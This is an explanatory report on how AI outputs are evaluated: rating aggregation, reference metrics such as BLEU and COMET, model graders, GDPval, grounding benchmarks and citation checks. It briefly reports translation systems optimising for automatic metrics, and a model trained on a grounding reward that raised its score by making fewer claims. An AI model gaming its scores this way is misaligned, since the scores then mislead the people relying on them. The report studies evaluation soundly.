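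Matching the experts also does not make a judgement correct. When a choice has measurable results, a benchmark can score those instead. *TasteVal* (2026) tests judgement about which experiments to run by measuring how well the resulting work performs. At least two experienced researchers attempted each task with the same computing budget and AI programmer as the models, and the better attempt set the expert baseline. A model could in principle be near chance at predicting researchers' opinions and still choose experiments that turn out well. A low TASTE score therefore shows that a model's preferences differ from those of a few researchers, who may or may not be right, but does not prove that the model has bad research judgement.

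### Combining the ratings

A team with several ratings of each output has to decide what to record. A majority vote takes little effort and gives the single label that most scoring software expects. It works well for questions with one right answer. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

On matters of judgement, a majority vote discards the minority's verdicts. If 30% of reviewers find each of the shop's replies impatient, every reply passes and the failure rate is zero. Votes also get facts wrong when only one reviewer has the relevant knowledge. If two reviewers haven't noticed that the boots were on final sale, they will outvote the one who has.

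In TASTE, discussion should have helped with disagreements that came from misreading or from not knowing earlier work. Baig and colleagues report that agreement with outside researchers rose from 53% before discussion to 68% afterwards, but the second figure includes only preferences held with strong confidence. Across all confidence levels, agreement fell from 53% to 49%. Among strongly confident preferences alone, it rose from 59% to 68%, but the later figure rests on only 58 comparisons, so the rise could be chance. Averaging each confident researcher's original score with their partner's gave 57% agreement, so discussion may have done more than pooling the scores, but the samples are again small. Discussion may mainly have helped people recognise when they had good grounds for confidence.

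Discussion can also produce agreement through deference, as happened when second reviewers followed the first in the pilot for DeepFact, the study of experts checking research reports. TASTE guarded against this by not requiring researchers to reach a consensus, and some still disagreed afterward. It also measured their agreement with researchers outside the discussion, who could not have deferred to anyone in it. A team that tries discussion should take both precautions and keep the original ratings, since a rise in agreement between the two people who talked could simply mean that one was more persuasive.

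The third option is to record the full distribution of judgements, such as 70% of reviewers passing a reply and 30% failing it, or the number who accepted each rating. This preserves real differences of judgement and lets whoever has to act on the results set the threshold. A shop might tolerate a reply that 30% of people find curt but withdraw one that 30% find insulting. Guerdan and colleagues treat the threshold as a policy decision. Using a majority vote makes that decision in advance by setting the threshold at half.

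Estimating the distribution of verdicts on a single output takes many ratings. If three of five reviewers pass a reply, the margin of error on that 60% is about 43 percentage points, and with twenty reviewers it is still 21. To estimate an overall rate, the shop would do better to collect one rating on each of 1,000 replies than five on each of 200, because rating a new reply adds more information than rating the same one again. It could then have several people rate a small subset to learn how much they differ. Averages can be stable even when reviewers disagree about individual outputs. In *EuroExec*, Arnal and colleagues report that two experts often disagreed about a particular set of answers, but about 100 questions were typically enough to separate each model from the next in the ranking with statistical confidence.

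A distribution of judgments also reflects only the group of people who gave them. Customers' views matter most on whether a reply was patient, so a rough distribution from people who have had to return a pair of boots would be better than a precise one from the company's own employees.

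## Comparison with reference documents

Asking several people about each new reply takes time, and the shop has to do it again whenever the assistant changes. Instead, it can have experts write a good answer to a particular question once, and compare later outputs with that answer. Software can measure how similar the two texts are, a model grader can read them side by side, or a person can choose the better one without knowing which one an expert wrote.

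This works only for questions prepared in advance. The shop could write answers to 200 typical refund questions and test each new version of the assistant on them. It can't do the same for the 10,000 questions that customers will send tomorrow, so the failure rate among real replies may differ from the rate on the test.

### Counting shared words

Suppose the expert's answer is "You can return the jacket within 30 days". The false reply "You can return the jacket within 90 days" shares seven of its eight words with that answer, while the correct reply "Refunds are accepted for thirty days after delivery" shares only "days". Any score that counts shared words will rate the false reply much higher.

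BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy), a score for machine translation that dates from 2002, also takes word order into account. It counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. If *pₙ* is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, then in its usual form

BLEU = *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

*B* is a penalty for short outputs. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − *r*/*c*), where *r* is the number of words in the reference and *c* the number in the output. For the false reply about the jacket, the four shares are 7/8, 5/7, 4/6 and 3/5, and BLEU is 0.71 out of 1. The correct reply has no two consecutive words in common with the reference, so it gets 0. "You can return the jacket" leaves out the deadline, but all its word sequences appear in the reference, so it would score 1 without the penalty and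 gets 0.55 with it.

ROUGE (recall-oriented understudy for gisting evaluation), which people mostly use for summaries, starts from the reference:

ROUGE-*n* = (n-grams of the reference that also occur in the output) / (all n-grams of the reference)

The reply without a deadline scores 5/8 for single-word matches. A reply that repeated the whole reference and then promised free return postage would get full marks, even if the promise were false. AWS recommends ROUGE as fast and cheap but warns that it penalises valid rephrasing.

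Writing several references for each question reduces the penalty for wording a correct answer differently. If the shop adds "Refunds are accepted for 30 days after delivery", the correct reply shares seven of its eight words with that reference. But the incorrect reply "Refunds are accepted for ninety days after delivery" also shares seven, so adding references doesn't make a wrong number easier to detect.

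### Embeddings and trained metrics

Later metrics try to compare meanings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a word in its context, and words that people use in similar ways get similar lists. BERTScore pairs each word of the reference with the most similar word in the output and averages the similarities:

*R* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(*rᵢ*, *oⱼ*)

Here *rᵢ* and *oⱼ* are the embeddings of the words in the reference and the output, *m* is the number of words in the reference, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. The metric also computes the average from the output to the reference, then combines the two averages. "Thirty" and "30" should now count as a near match. But "30" and "90" also appear in similar contexts, so the false reply probably still scores well.

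A trained metric learns from human ratings. COMET, a widely used one, is a neural network that takes the source text, a translation and a reference, and predicts the score a person would give the translation. It could in principle learn that a wrong number is worse than an unusual synonym. But the 2022 version learned mainly from ratings people gave to translations between 2017 and 2019, so the shop would have no reason to trust it on refund replies without testing it on them first.

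### How well the metrics track human ratings of translations

Machine translation has the longest record of checking such metrics against human judgements. WMT is an annual conference where research teams test their translation systems on the same texts. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared 48 automatic raters with human judgements of translations in 16 language pairs, 14 of which had reference translations.

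The first score in the table below measures whether a metric's scores and the human ratings favor the same one of two translation systems, with similar confidence. The second is the share of pairs of translations of the same passage for which the metric's scores and the human ratings agree on which translation is better, or that the two are tied. Both are averages over the language pairs with reference translations.

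| Metric | Method | Comparing systems | Comparing single translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Language model, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Reasoning model with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER-No-Ref | Reasoning model without reference | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| YiSi-1 | Embeddings | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Runs of shared characters | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Shared words | 0.770 | 0.543 |
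| COMET-22 | Trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Reads only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |

The last row is a program deliberately given neither the source nor the reference, so it can't measure whether a translation is accurate. On single translations, the best metric beat it by only 6 percentage points. All the metrics do better at comparing systems, because errors on individual passages partly cancel out over a whole test. A similarity score might therefore help the shop decide which of two versions gives answers closer to the experts' over 200 questions, but it is a poor way to check whether one customer got the right deadline.

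TASER gives the clearest evidence that references help, because its developers entered it with and without them. References added 5 points on single translations and about 1 point on comparisons between systems. Apparently, a strong language model can rank systems without references, but it can't judge individual outputs without them as easily.

The older metrics' strong results surprised the organisers, because in recent years trained metrics had been better than chrF and BERTScore at scoring single passages. The 2025 texts were longer, deliberately difficult and in a wider variety of languages, any of which might have hurt metrics trained on earlier rounds. The organisers also used chrF to choose which passages people would rate, keeping the half that the systems had translated most differently. That may have favoured metrics that compare spelling, since it left out passages where they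 had few differences to compare.

COMET's score is also low partly because some of the translation systems optimise their output for automatic metrics. When Lavie and colleagues excluded these systems, COMET's agreement with people about which system was better rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's barely changed. A high score is weaker evidence of quality once developers optimise for it, as with the thumbs-up votes in GPT-4o's training.

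These figures are a year old. WMT (2026) met in Budapest on 28 and 29 October with a new test of automatic evaluation. The programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page opens with a findings paper on "Human Evaluation at Scale", so researchers evidently still consider human raters necessary. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) argue that automatic metrics should reduce the number of human ratings a team needs rather than replace them. A later section explains their method.

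Translation is also a favourable case for these metrics, because a translation has to stay close to its source. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested the same metrics on finance, maths and reasoning questions. They used each metric to pick the correct one of two answers, choosing whichever was more similar to a correct reference. Agreement with human verdicts (kappa) was 0.15 for BLEU, 0.26 for ROUGE and 0.18 to 0.35 for five embedding models. A kappa of 0.15 here means that BLEU picked the right answer a little under 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

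### Giving the reference to a model grader

*No Free Labels* mainly examined how much a reference answer helps a language model grade other answers. Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote 160 questions with worked solutions, such as how a two-year lease on some telephones would affect a firm's accounts. Writing and checking each one took about an hour. The researchers added 40 questions from MT-Bench, an older chatbot test with reference answers written by GPT-4, and found that 15 of those 40 answers were wrong or badly reasoned. One gave the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as zero instead of 3. The researchers corrected these references before using them.

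Six language models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then graded the answers under three conditions: with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, and with a human-written reference. The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with people when it had to choose which of two answers was correct.

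| Reference | Kappa on questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Kappa on questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Human-written | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o graded well only on questions it could answer itself. On the others, using its own wrong answer as a reference didn't help and may have made its grading worse, though the drop in kappa from 0.30 to 0.16 could be chance. Human-written references made up most of the shortfall on those questions. When judging one answer at a time, as the shop's grader would, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with human-written references, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o without any.

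Krumdick and colleagues also tested whether the references worked because people had written them. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, they compared human-written references with GPT-4o's own answers, which a person had confirmed were correct. Average kappa was 0.69 with the human-written references and 0.61 with the confirmed answers, a difference that could be due to chance. It was 0.46 with no reference and about the same (0.50) with the answer to an unrelated question. It fell to 0.21 when someone had edited the reference to make it subtly wrong, so such a reference is worse than none. The researchers conclude that a team can let a model draft its references as long as people check them, although this may make the grader more lenient towards its own answers.

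The design may make the references look somewhat better than they are. The human markers also had the reference and were told to treat it as correct even if they noticed an error. Their agreement with a model grader that had the same reference partly shows that both can follow it, but doesn't show that it is correct.

The analysts' keys were good but not perfect. One solution printed in the paper divides $183,160,000 by $550,750,000 and gets 33.24% instead of 33.26%. The error is harmless there because the solution then rounds to 33%, but a grader that required a match to two decimal places would fail anyone who did the division correctly. GPT-4o occasionally overruled a faulty reference. When one reference swapped the definitions of an annuity and a retirement account, GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and passed the correct answer, despite an instruction that the reference was always right.

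The graders in this study are old. GPT-4o answered only 68% of the finance questions correctly. Current models would presumably do better, so they would need a reference on fewer questions. But teams often write test questions because existing models fail them, and a grader is likely to need the reference most on those questions.

### Blind comparison with an expert's own work

A sales presentation or a financial model has no short answer for a grader to look up, and two good ones may share hardly a sentence, but a person can still say which of two is better. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, applies this approach to work from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, any files it needed, and the finished product.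 The main results cover 220 of these tasks, five per occupation, which take a professional nearly seven hours on average.

Other professionals from the same occupation then received the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each AI model attempted each task three times, and three people judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At over an hour each, these would take one person about a year of work. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models tended to use em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. A grader's strong feelings about AI could therefore have influenced the rankings.

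The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. The margin of error is between 2 and 7 points, depending on how similar the nine comparisons for each task were to one another. The win rates in the paper's cost estimates are 39.0% for GPT-5 and 12.5% for the older GPT-4o. All these models are more than a year old, so the percentages are weak evidence of what AI can do now.

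Two graders gave the same verdict 71% of the time. If all their disagreements came from random mistakes, and ties were rare, each grader would be wrong in about 18% of comparisons. Such mistakes pull a win rate towards 50%, so GPT-5's 39% would correspond to a true rate of about 33%, by the formula for imperfect reviewers given earlier. If the graders instead valued different things, there is no true rate to recover, and 39% is how often a randomly chosen professional would prefer GPT-5's work.

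Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a model to do the comparisons. It agreed with the human graders 66% of the time, which they describe as only 5 points below the agreement between people. Because random choices would agree about half the time, it is fairer to say that the model got roughly three quarters of the way from chance to human-level agreement. The model can't grade every task, and OpenAI still recommends human comparison.

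Work that loses to a professional's can still be usable. When further experts rated GPT-5's work in cases it had lost, they judged it bad or catastrophic in about 29% of ratings (catastrophic in roughly 3%), acceptable but weaker than the human's in nearly half, and better than the human's in 23%. If GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, then about 18% of its work both lost and was unfit for use. A manager deciding whether to let staff use the model might care much more about that 18% than about the 39% of comparisons it didn't lose. A win doesn't guarantee good work, because the professional's version may also have been poor.

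A preference also combines judgments about several qualities. Claude did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, such as the stray black squares in more than half of its PDF files. Telling it to check the files before submitting them removed the squares and, together with other advice on presentation, raised its win rate by 5 points. The researchers identified the formatting problem from the graders' written reasons for their choices, and could not have done so from the overall win rate alone.

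### Writing references

AWS prefers the list of required facts described earlier, and reserves complete reference answers for cases where exact wording or structure matters, such as in regulated industries. If the law required the shop to state a customer's right to cancel in specific words, a complete answer would be the better reference.

Neither kind of reference covers everything an assistant might add. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test based on American companies' official filings, instructs its model grader to check that an answer covers the key points of the reference and does not contradict it. The grader may not mark down additional statements, because the reference cannot be used to check whether they are true. This rule avoids penalizing an assistant for correct information that the expert left out, but it would also pass a reply that gave the right deadline and falsely promised free return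 postage.

The questions matter as much as the answers. Microsoft's *Ground Truth Curation Process for AI Systems* (2025) describes a team building an assistant for a business customer. The team collected dozens of questions in a workshop with the assistant's future users, wrote a database query for each question, and ran the query on different kinds of case, including an ordinary one, one where the right answer was that no records exist, and one with an unusually large result. The customer's experts read the results in a spreadsheet and sent back corrections, and the team repeated the cycle. For the shop, equivalent cases might be boots that arrived last week, boots on final sale, and an order that came in four parcels on different days.

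AWS also advises taking test questions from real conversations, especially those that went badly. This is a sensible way to check that old faults haven't returned, but such a test, like a batch of flagged replies, is a poor guide to the overall failure rate.

Someone other than the writer should check each reference answer. For *BigFinanceBench* (2026), 52 finance professionals wrote 928 problems, and a different expert independently verified every reference answer. Writers had to carry exact intermediate values through a calculation and round only the final figure, and the checkers looked at how much rounding error the scoring allowed. Without rules like these, the more exact of two answers can receive the lower score.

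Translators who write references for WMT must start from scratch rather than edit a machine's draft. If a reference began as one system's output, that system's later translations would resemble it and get higher similarity scores as a result. The same could happen if the shop's experts edited the current assistant's replies to save time and then used them as references to judge a competitor's product.

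### When the facts change

Suppose the shop extends its return period from 30 days to 45. Every reference with the old figure is now wrong, so an assistant that uses the new policy will fail the test and one that uses the old policy will pass. Krumdick and colleagues' results with edited references suggest that a model grader would mostly follow the outdated reference. An outdated reference is more dangerous than a missing one because it looks the same as a current one.

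Microsoft's stored queries offer a partial solution. A team can rerun them when the records change and get fresh answers without asking the experts to rewrite anything. The shop could store a deadline as "delivery date plus the current return period" and let software fill in the date. A person would still need to notice when the rule itself changes, for instance if the period started at dispatch instead of delivery. If the shop recorded which policy each reference depends on, that person would at least know which references to check.

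Some facts change too often for establishing ground truth to be worth the effort. *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that do financial work, scores accuracy only on questions about a company's own accounting records. For research on a company's performance and for business briefings, it instead checks whether the agent's sources support what the agent wrote, because the truth "can sometimes be subjective and rapidly evolving over time".

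### When the output is better than the reference

A similarity score penalises differences from the reference, even when they are improvements. If the expert wrote "You can return the jacket within 30 days" and the assistant replies "You have until 14 June, and you can hand it in at any of our stores", the assistant's version is more helpful to the customer, but its BLEU score is close to zero. A model grader with the same reference can recognise a good paraphrase, but it will have more trouble when the assistant's reply accounts for something the expert missed. If the jacket was on final sale and the expert overlooked this, the reply "Sorry, this item can't be returned" is correct but contradicts the reference.

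Even careful experts can produce reference documents with shortcomings. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), experts graded financial models of Cisco's takeover of Splunk against a list of criteria. The human professional spent 20 hours on the task and scored 77.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.9% and GPT 5.4 scored 69.9%, each in under an hour. This is only one task, but a test that used the professional's work as the reference would have treated its shortcomings as part of the right answer.

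A blind comparison can at least record that the output was better than the human work. Patwardhan and colleagues count this among the advantages of GDPval, because a model's score isn't capped at the level of the human work. But the win rate becomes less informative as models improve. Two models that beat the professional 95% and 97% of the time are hard to tell apart, although one may be much better than the other. The researchers suggest replacing the human work with a strong model's when this happens. Graders would then have to choose between two pieces of work that may both be better than their own, which will be harder if the advantage lies in a calculation they wouldn't have thought to do.

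For questions of fact, the shop could use the audit-then-score method from *DeepFact* and re-examine a reference whenever the assistant contradicts it. If the assistant contradicted the references on 20 of 200 questions, re-examining those 20 at ten minutes each would take a little over three hours. This would still miss any error that the assistant and the expert shared.

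## Comparison with source material

Researchers call an output "grounded" when the source material supports everything in it. One source can be used to check replies to many questions, whereas an expert's reference answer covers only one. For example, a checker can use a shop's refund policy to score any reply about refunds, even if nobody foresaw the question and no reference answer exists.

### From claims to a score

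In the usual method, a person or a language model splits the output into claims and looks for the source passage that bears on each one. The checker then decides whether that passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it, and combines the verdicts into a score.

Suppose the assistant writes: "You can return the boots within 30 days of delivery if they're undamaged and weren't sold as final sale. Send them in the original box with your order number. We'll refund your card within three working days, and return postage is free."

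| Claim | Shop's policy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Returns are possible for 30 days after delivery | 30 days from delivery | Supported |
| The boots must be undamaged | Undamaged goods only | Supported |
| Final-sale boots don't qualify | Final sale excluded | Supported |
| The boots must be in the original box | Original box required | Supported |
| The parcel must include the order number | Order number required | Supported |
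| The refund goes to the customer's card | Refund to the card used | Supported |
| The refund takes up to three working days | Up to ten working days | Contradicted |
| Return postage is free | No rule on postage | Not mentioned |

Six of the eight claims have support, so the score is 75%. The other two fail in different ways. If the policy is up to date, the promise of a refund in three days is wrong. Free postage may be a real offer that appears only on the delivery page. The shop should keep the three counts separate, because 75% alone doesn't show how many claims conflict with the policy.

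The score is the share of the assistant's claims that the source supports, so saying less can improve it. "We have a returns policy" scores 100% but doesn't tell the customer what the policy is. Training can push models toward saying less. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) trained language models with a reward for grounding alone. One model's grounding score rose from 24% to 47%, but its claims per answer fell from 21 to 15, and its coverage of the points a good answer should contain fell from 23% to 14%. Another model, Qwen3-4B, roughly doubled its grounding score without losing coverage, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

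Claim-by-claim scoring became popular with FActScore in 2023, which splits a text into single facts and checks each against a knowledge source. Researchers have mostly applied it to narrow tasks such as biographies, according to *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026). SAFE, from Google DeepMind in 2024, has a language model search the web for evidence on each fact instead of relying on a fixed source. Its developers also proposed a score that penalises short answers. If *P* is the share of claims with support, *S* their number, and *K* the number of supported claims a reader would want, then

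*R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1) and score = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

With *K* set at 6, the eight-claim reply scores 0.86 and a reply with a single supported claim scores 0.29. But the score doesn't depend on which six claims are supported, so an assistant could earn full marks by reciting the rules on gift cards even if the question was about something else.

### Where the steps go wrong

A claim can lose its context when a checker splits a sentence. "You can return the boots if they weren't on final sale" might become "You can return the boots", which is false for some customers. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada et al., 2026) adopts a splitting procedure meant to restore that context. Once the statements are separated, a language model replaces pronouns with names, restores missing times, causes and comparisons, adds presuppositions, and revises anything too vague to check.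 The people who labelled the results discarded only 20 claims as unclear and kept 1,913, but a clear claim can still differ in meaning from the original sentence.

Showing the checker the whole answer also supplies the context, but Niwa and colleagues found that this can make the checker less accurate. They gave LLM-jp-4, a small open model, the passage that settled each claim. It judged 54% of the claims supported when it saw only the claim and the passage, and 93% when it also saw the question and full answer, apparently because it treated the rest of the answer as evidence. All four open models they tested got much worse in this way, while GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 changed comparatively little.

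Sometimes the error is in the relationship between claims. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* describes AI summaries of 31 phone calls between doctors. Two of the summaries listed events in the wrong order. A checker that looked up each event separately could have approved all the events and missed the error.

Checking a claim is harder when the model must also find the evidence. When Niwa and colleagues supplied the exact passage, their six models scored between 0.69 and 0.77 on macro-F1, a measure that gives rare verdicts as much weight as common ones. When the models had to find the passage in extracts from up to ten web pages, they scored between 0.46 and 0.71. Evidence may also be spread over several documents. The shop's policy gives 30 days and the order record gives a delivery date of 15 May, so a checker that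 compares the claim "you have until 14 June" with one document at a time will find it in neither.

"Not mentioned" often means only that the checker didn't find the relevant passage. Niwa and colleagues allowed for this when their three annotators disagreed. If one found evidence for or against a claim and the other two found none, they based the label on that evidence. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) suggests that automatic checkers have the same weakness. It audited VeriScore, a successor to FActScore that checks claims against web search results. On claims where the human annotators agreed with one another, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones.

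Even with the right passage, the checker has to decide how much inference to allow. "You have until 14 June" takes only simple arithmetic, and most people would accept it. Medical inferences are less clear. In one of the doctors' calls, the referring physician mentioned an altered mental state and a history of cirrhosis, and the AI summary added hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver disease. Raters labelled inferences like this as hallucinations because nobody had stated them in the call, but did not report them as inaccurate. Another team might have accepted them and found a lower error rate for the same summaries, so the rule on inference belongs in the written instructions.

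Combining the verdicts usually gives every claim the same weight. If an assistant wrongly tells someone that calling an ambulance in Japan costs money, then adds nine correct details about the service, it scores 90%. In Niwa and colleagues' data, only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question, and all six models checked those less accurately than the supplementary ones, by 4 to 12 percentage points. (The gap was statistically significant for three of the six.)

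Omissions don't affect the score, because the method starts from what the output contains. To find them, someone has to start from the source and ask what the customer needed to know. Criteria for completeness, which the next section covers, specify in advance what the customer needs to know.

### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark tests whether models stick to a document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its 1,719 prompts, half of which are private so that developers can't train on them. Each prompt contains a document, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents average 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), with a maximum of 32,000. They cover fields such as finance, law and medicine, but the designers left out requests that need calculation or specialist knowledge.

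Under this scoring, a response counts as accurate only if every claim that needs support has it. These scores therefore look much lower than the share of supported claims would. If each claim in a 20-claim response independently had a 98% chance of being supported, only 67% of such responses would pass.

Model graders also decide whether the response addresses the request. In one of Jacovi and colleagues' examples, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response is that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The document supports that sentence, but the graders should disqualify it as unhelpful, and it then counts as inaccurate. In the first version of the benchmark, a response was disqualified only if three graders agreed. This removed only the worst responses and lowered models' scores by 1% to 5%.

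Jacovi and colleagues' tests of different instructions give some evidence that splitting a response into sentences is worthwhile. When GPT-4o gave one verdict on a whole response, it passed 94% of the responses that people had judged ungrounded. When it had to label each sentence strictly, it passed only 32% of them, but it also wrongly failed 17% of the grounded responses, up from 1%.

The second version replaced the graders with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, report scores from December 2025:

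| Model | FACTS Grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 |

Each score has a margin of 2 to 3 points. The best score on the first version was 83.6, but the graders have since changed, so the difference doesn't mean models got worse. Both graders also appear near the top of the table. In the first version, models rated their own responses about 3% higher on average than other models' responses, and the second version no longer has a Claude grader to offset this.

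The graders' errors matter more than their bias toward particular models. Cheng and colleagues compared the graders' verdicts with human ratings of 320 responses, and the published precision and recall imply that 68 of these were ungrounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 and wrongly failed 42 of the 252 grounded responses. GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly failed 69. If the graders made mistakes at the same rates on the benchmark, a model with perfectly grounded responses would score only about 78, so 74.2 might be close to the maximum. The error rates probably vary between models, though. At these rates, a model with no grounded responses would still score about 42, but o4-mini scored 29.3. Its score could also be explained by many of its responses being disqualified as unhelpful.

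These models are a year old. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites more recent results from a leaderboard by the company Vectara, which measures how often models add unsupported material when they summarise a document. General progress in AI has evidently not removed this problem. In October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI did so 6.5% to 19.2% of the time, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

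### How accurate the checkers are

Hobbs and Hinson mainly describe their own checker, GauntletScore, which asks several AI models about each part of a claim and combines their answers. They tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, in which each claim has a document and a human label. The standard measure is balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. It is the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects.

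GauntletScore reached 79.5%, matching the best system on the public leaderboard. Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore, but they fixed its design before the test and released its verdict on every claim, so others can verify the score. GauntletScore accepted 82% of supported claims and caught 77% of unsupported ones. One of the models inside it, used alone, accepted 89% and caught 67%.

For the shop, these rates would produce many false alarms. Suppose 950 of 1,000 claims are supported and 50 are unsupported. A checker like GauntletScore would flag about 39 of the unsupported claims and 172 of the supported ones, so fewer than one flag in five would be correct. If its errors were independent, only 20% of replies with eight supported claims would avoid a flag. A short refund policy is probably easier to check against than the benchmark's documents, and the shop could test this by running the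 checker on claims with known labels.

Long summaries that are mostly right cause particular trouble. One dataset pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences, where the error is often a single wrong time or name. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries and the model used alone caught 21. In a review of 15 cases where only GauntletScore was right, reading the summary one sentence at a time made the difference in eight. (AI agents did that review, and no person checked it.)

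Some of the remaining error may come from the human labels. The leading checkers all score about 60% on ExpertQA, and experts in the DeepFact study had already overturned some of that dataset's labels. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used language models to find potentially ambiguous or mistaken labels in several such datasets and flagged 344 of 1,749 items for people to re-examine. A flagged label isn't necessarily wrong, but a checker that always gave the right verdict would probably still score below 100% on these datasets.

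### Citations in search engines and research agents

When an AI system searches the web and cites what it finds, someone can check each citation as well as each claim. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues) checked both in August 2025 for nine public systems, a mix of search engines that write an answer and research agents that produce long reports. Of its 303 questions, 168 were about debated issues such as alternative energy and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

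A language model split each answer into statements and set aside irrelevant ones such as "That's a great question!" Software downloaded the text of the sources but failed for about 15% of the links. The researchers then built two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One grid records which sources each statement cites, and the other records which sources support it, according to a language model.

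Comparing the grids gives two measures. Citation accuracy is the share of an answer's citations that point to a source supporting the statement. Citation thoroughness is the number of accurate citations divided by the number of supporting pairs, each made up of a statement and a source that supports it. In the researchers' example, an answer has seven citations, four of which are accurate, and there are ten supporting pairs. Citation accuracy is therefore 4/7 (57%) and thoroughness is 4/10 (40%).

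| System | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Bing Chat | 65.8% | 20.5% | 23.1% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Perplexity search | 49.0% | 23.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4.5 search | 39.8% | 23.8% | 47.0% |
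| GPT-5 search | 31.4% | 17.9% | 58.9% |

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues summarise citation accuracy as 40% to 80% across systems, though GPT-5's ordinary web search falls below that range. Even in the best system, about one citation in five pointed to a page that didn't support the statement. Listing more sources didn't reliably help. YouChat Deep Research listed an average of 57 per answer, but three quarters of its relevant statements had no support in any of them.

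Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity Deep Research had 58% accurate citations, but almost none of its relevant statements had support. An accurate citation means that a listed source supports the statement, so most of the accurate citations would have to belong to statements the model had classified as irrelevant. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another.

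The support verdicts are uncertain. On 100 checks, the language model's verdicts correlated with human labels at 0.62, which would mean about 81% agreement if the yes-or-no labels were evenly split. The grid also tests each source separately, so a statement that correctly combines two sources can count as unsupported. The finding that citations often fail seems reliable, especially as the EBU and BBC's journalists also found sourcing to be the most common problem. The systems' exact ranking is less certain, and all of them may have changed since.

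### Clinical notes and the consultation

In medicine, the source can be a recording of what the doctor and patient said. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested an AI scribe on video recordings of simulated medication histories, in which a patient goes through the medicines they take. Of 2,160 data points, 46 (2.1%) were wrong when compared with a human scribe's record. The AI had entered 36 incorrectly and left out 10. One error recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies, which could matter far more than a misspelt name.

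Free-text notes may show the opposite pattern, with more omissions than inventions. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a larger study by Asgari and colleagues, which covered 12,999 sentences labelled by clinicians. The rate of invented content was 1.47% and the rate of omissions was 3.45%. The clinicians judged 44% of the inventions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. The AI might have omitted more than it invented because it has to choose what to include in a free-text note, whereas a medication history has fixed fields that make gaps easy to see.

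A low rate of invented sentences can still affect many notes. If these sentences were spread at random, a note of 30 sentences would have a 36% chance of containing at least one. They probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would lower that figure, but a doctor signing 20 notes a day would still see them regularly.

### Supported, cited and true

A checker can ask whether a claim is in the source material, whether the cited document supports it, and whether it is true. The answers often agree, but they can differ when a source is outdated. Suppose again that the shop now allows 45 days, but its help page still gives 30. The assistant has that page and a delivery page, which correctly gives a delivery time of three days.

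| Claim and citation | In the source material? | Does the cited page support it? | True? |
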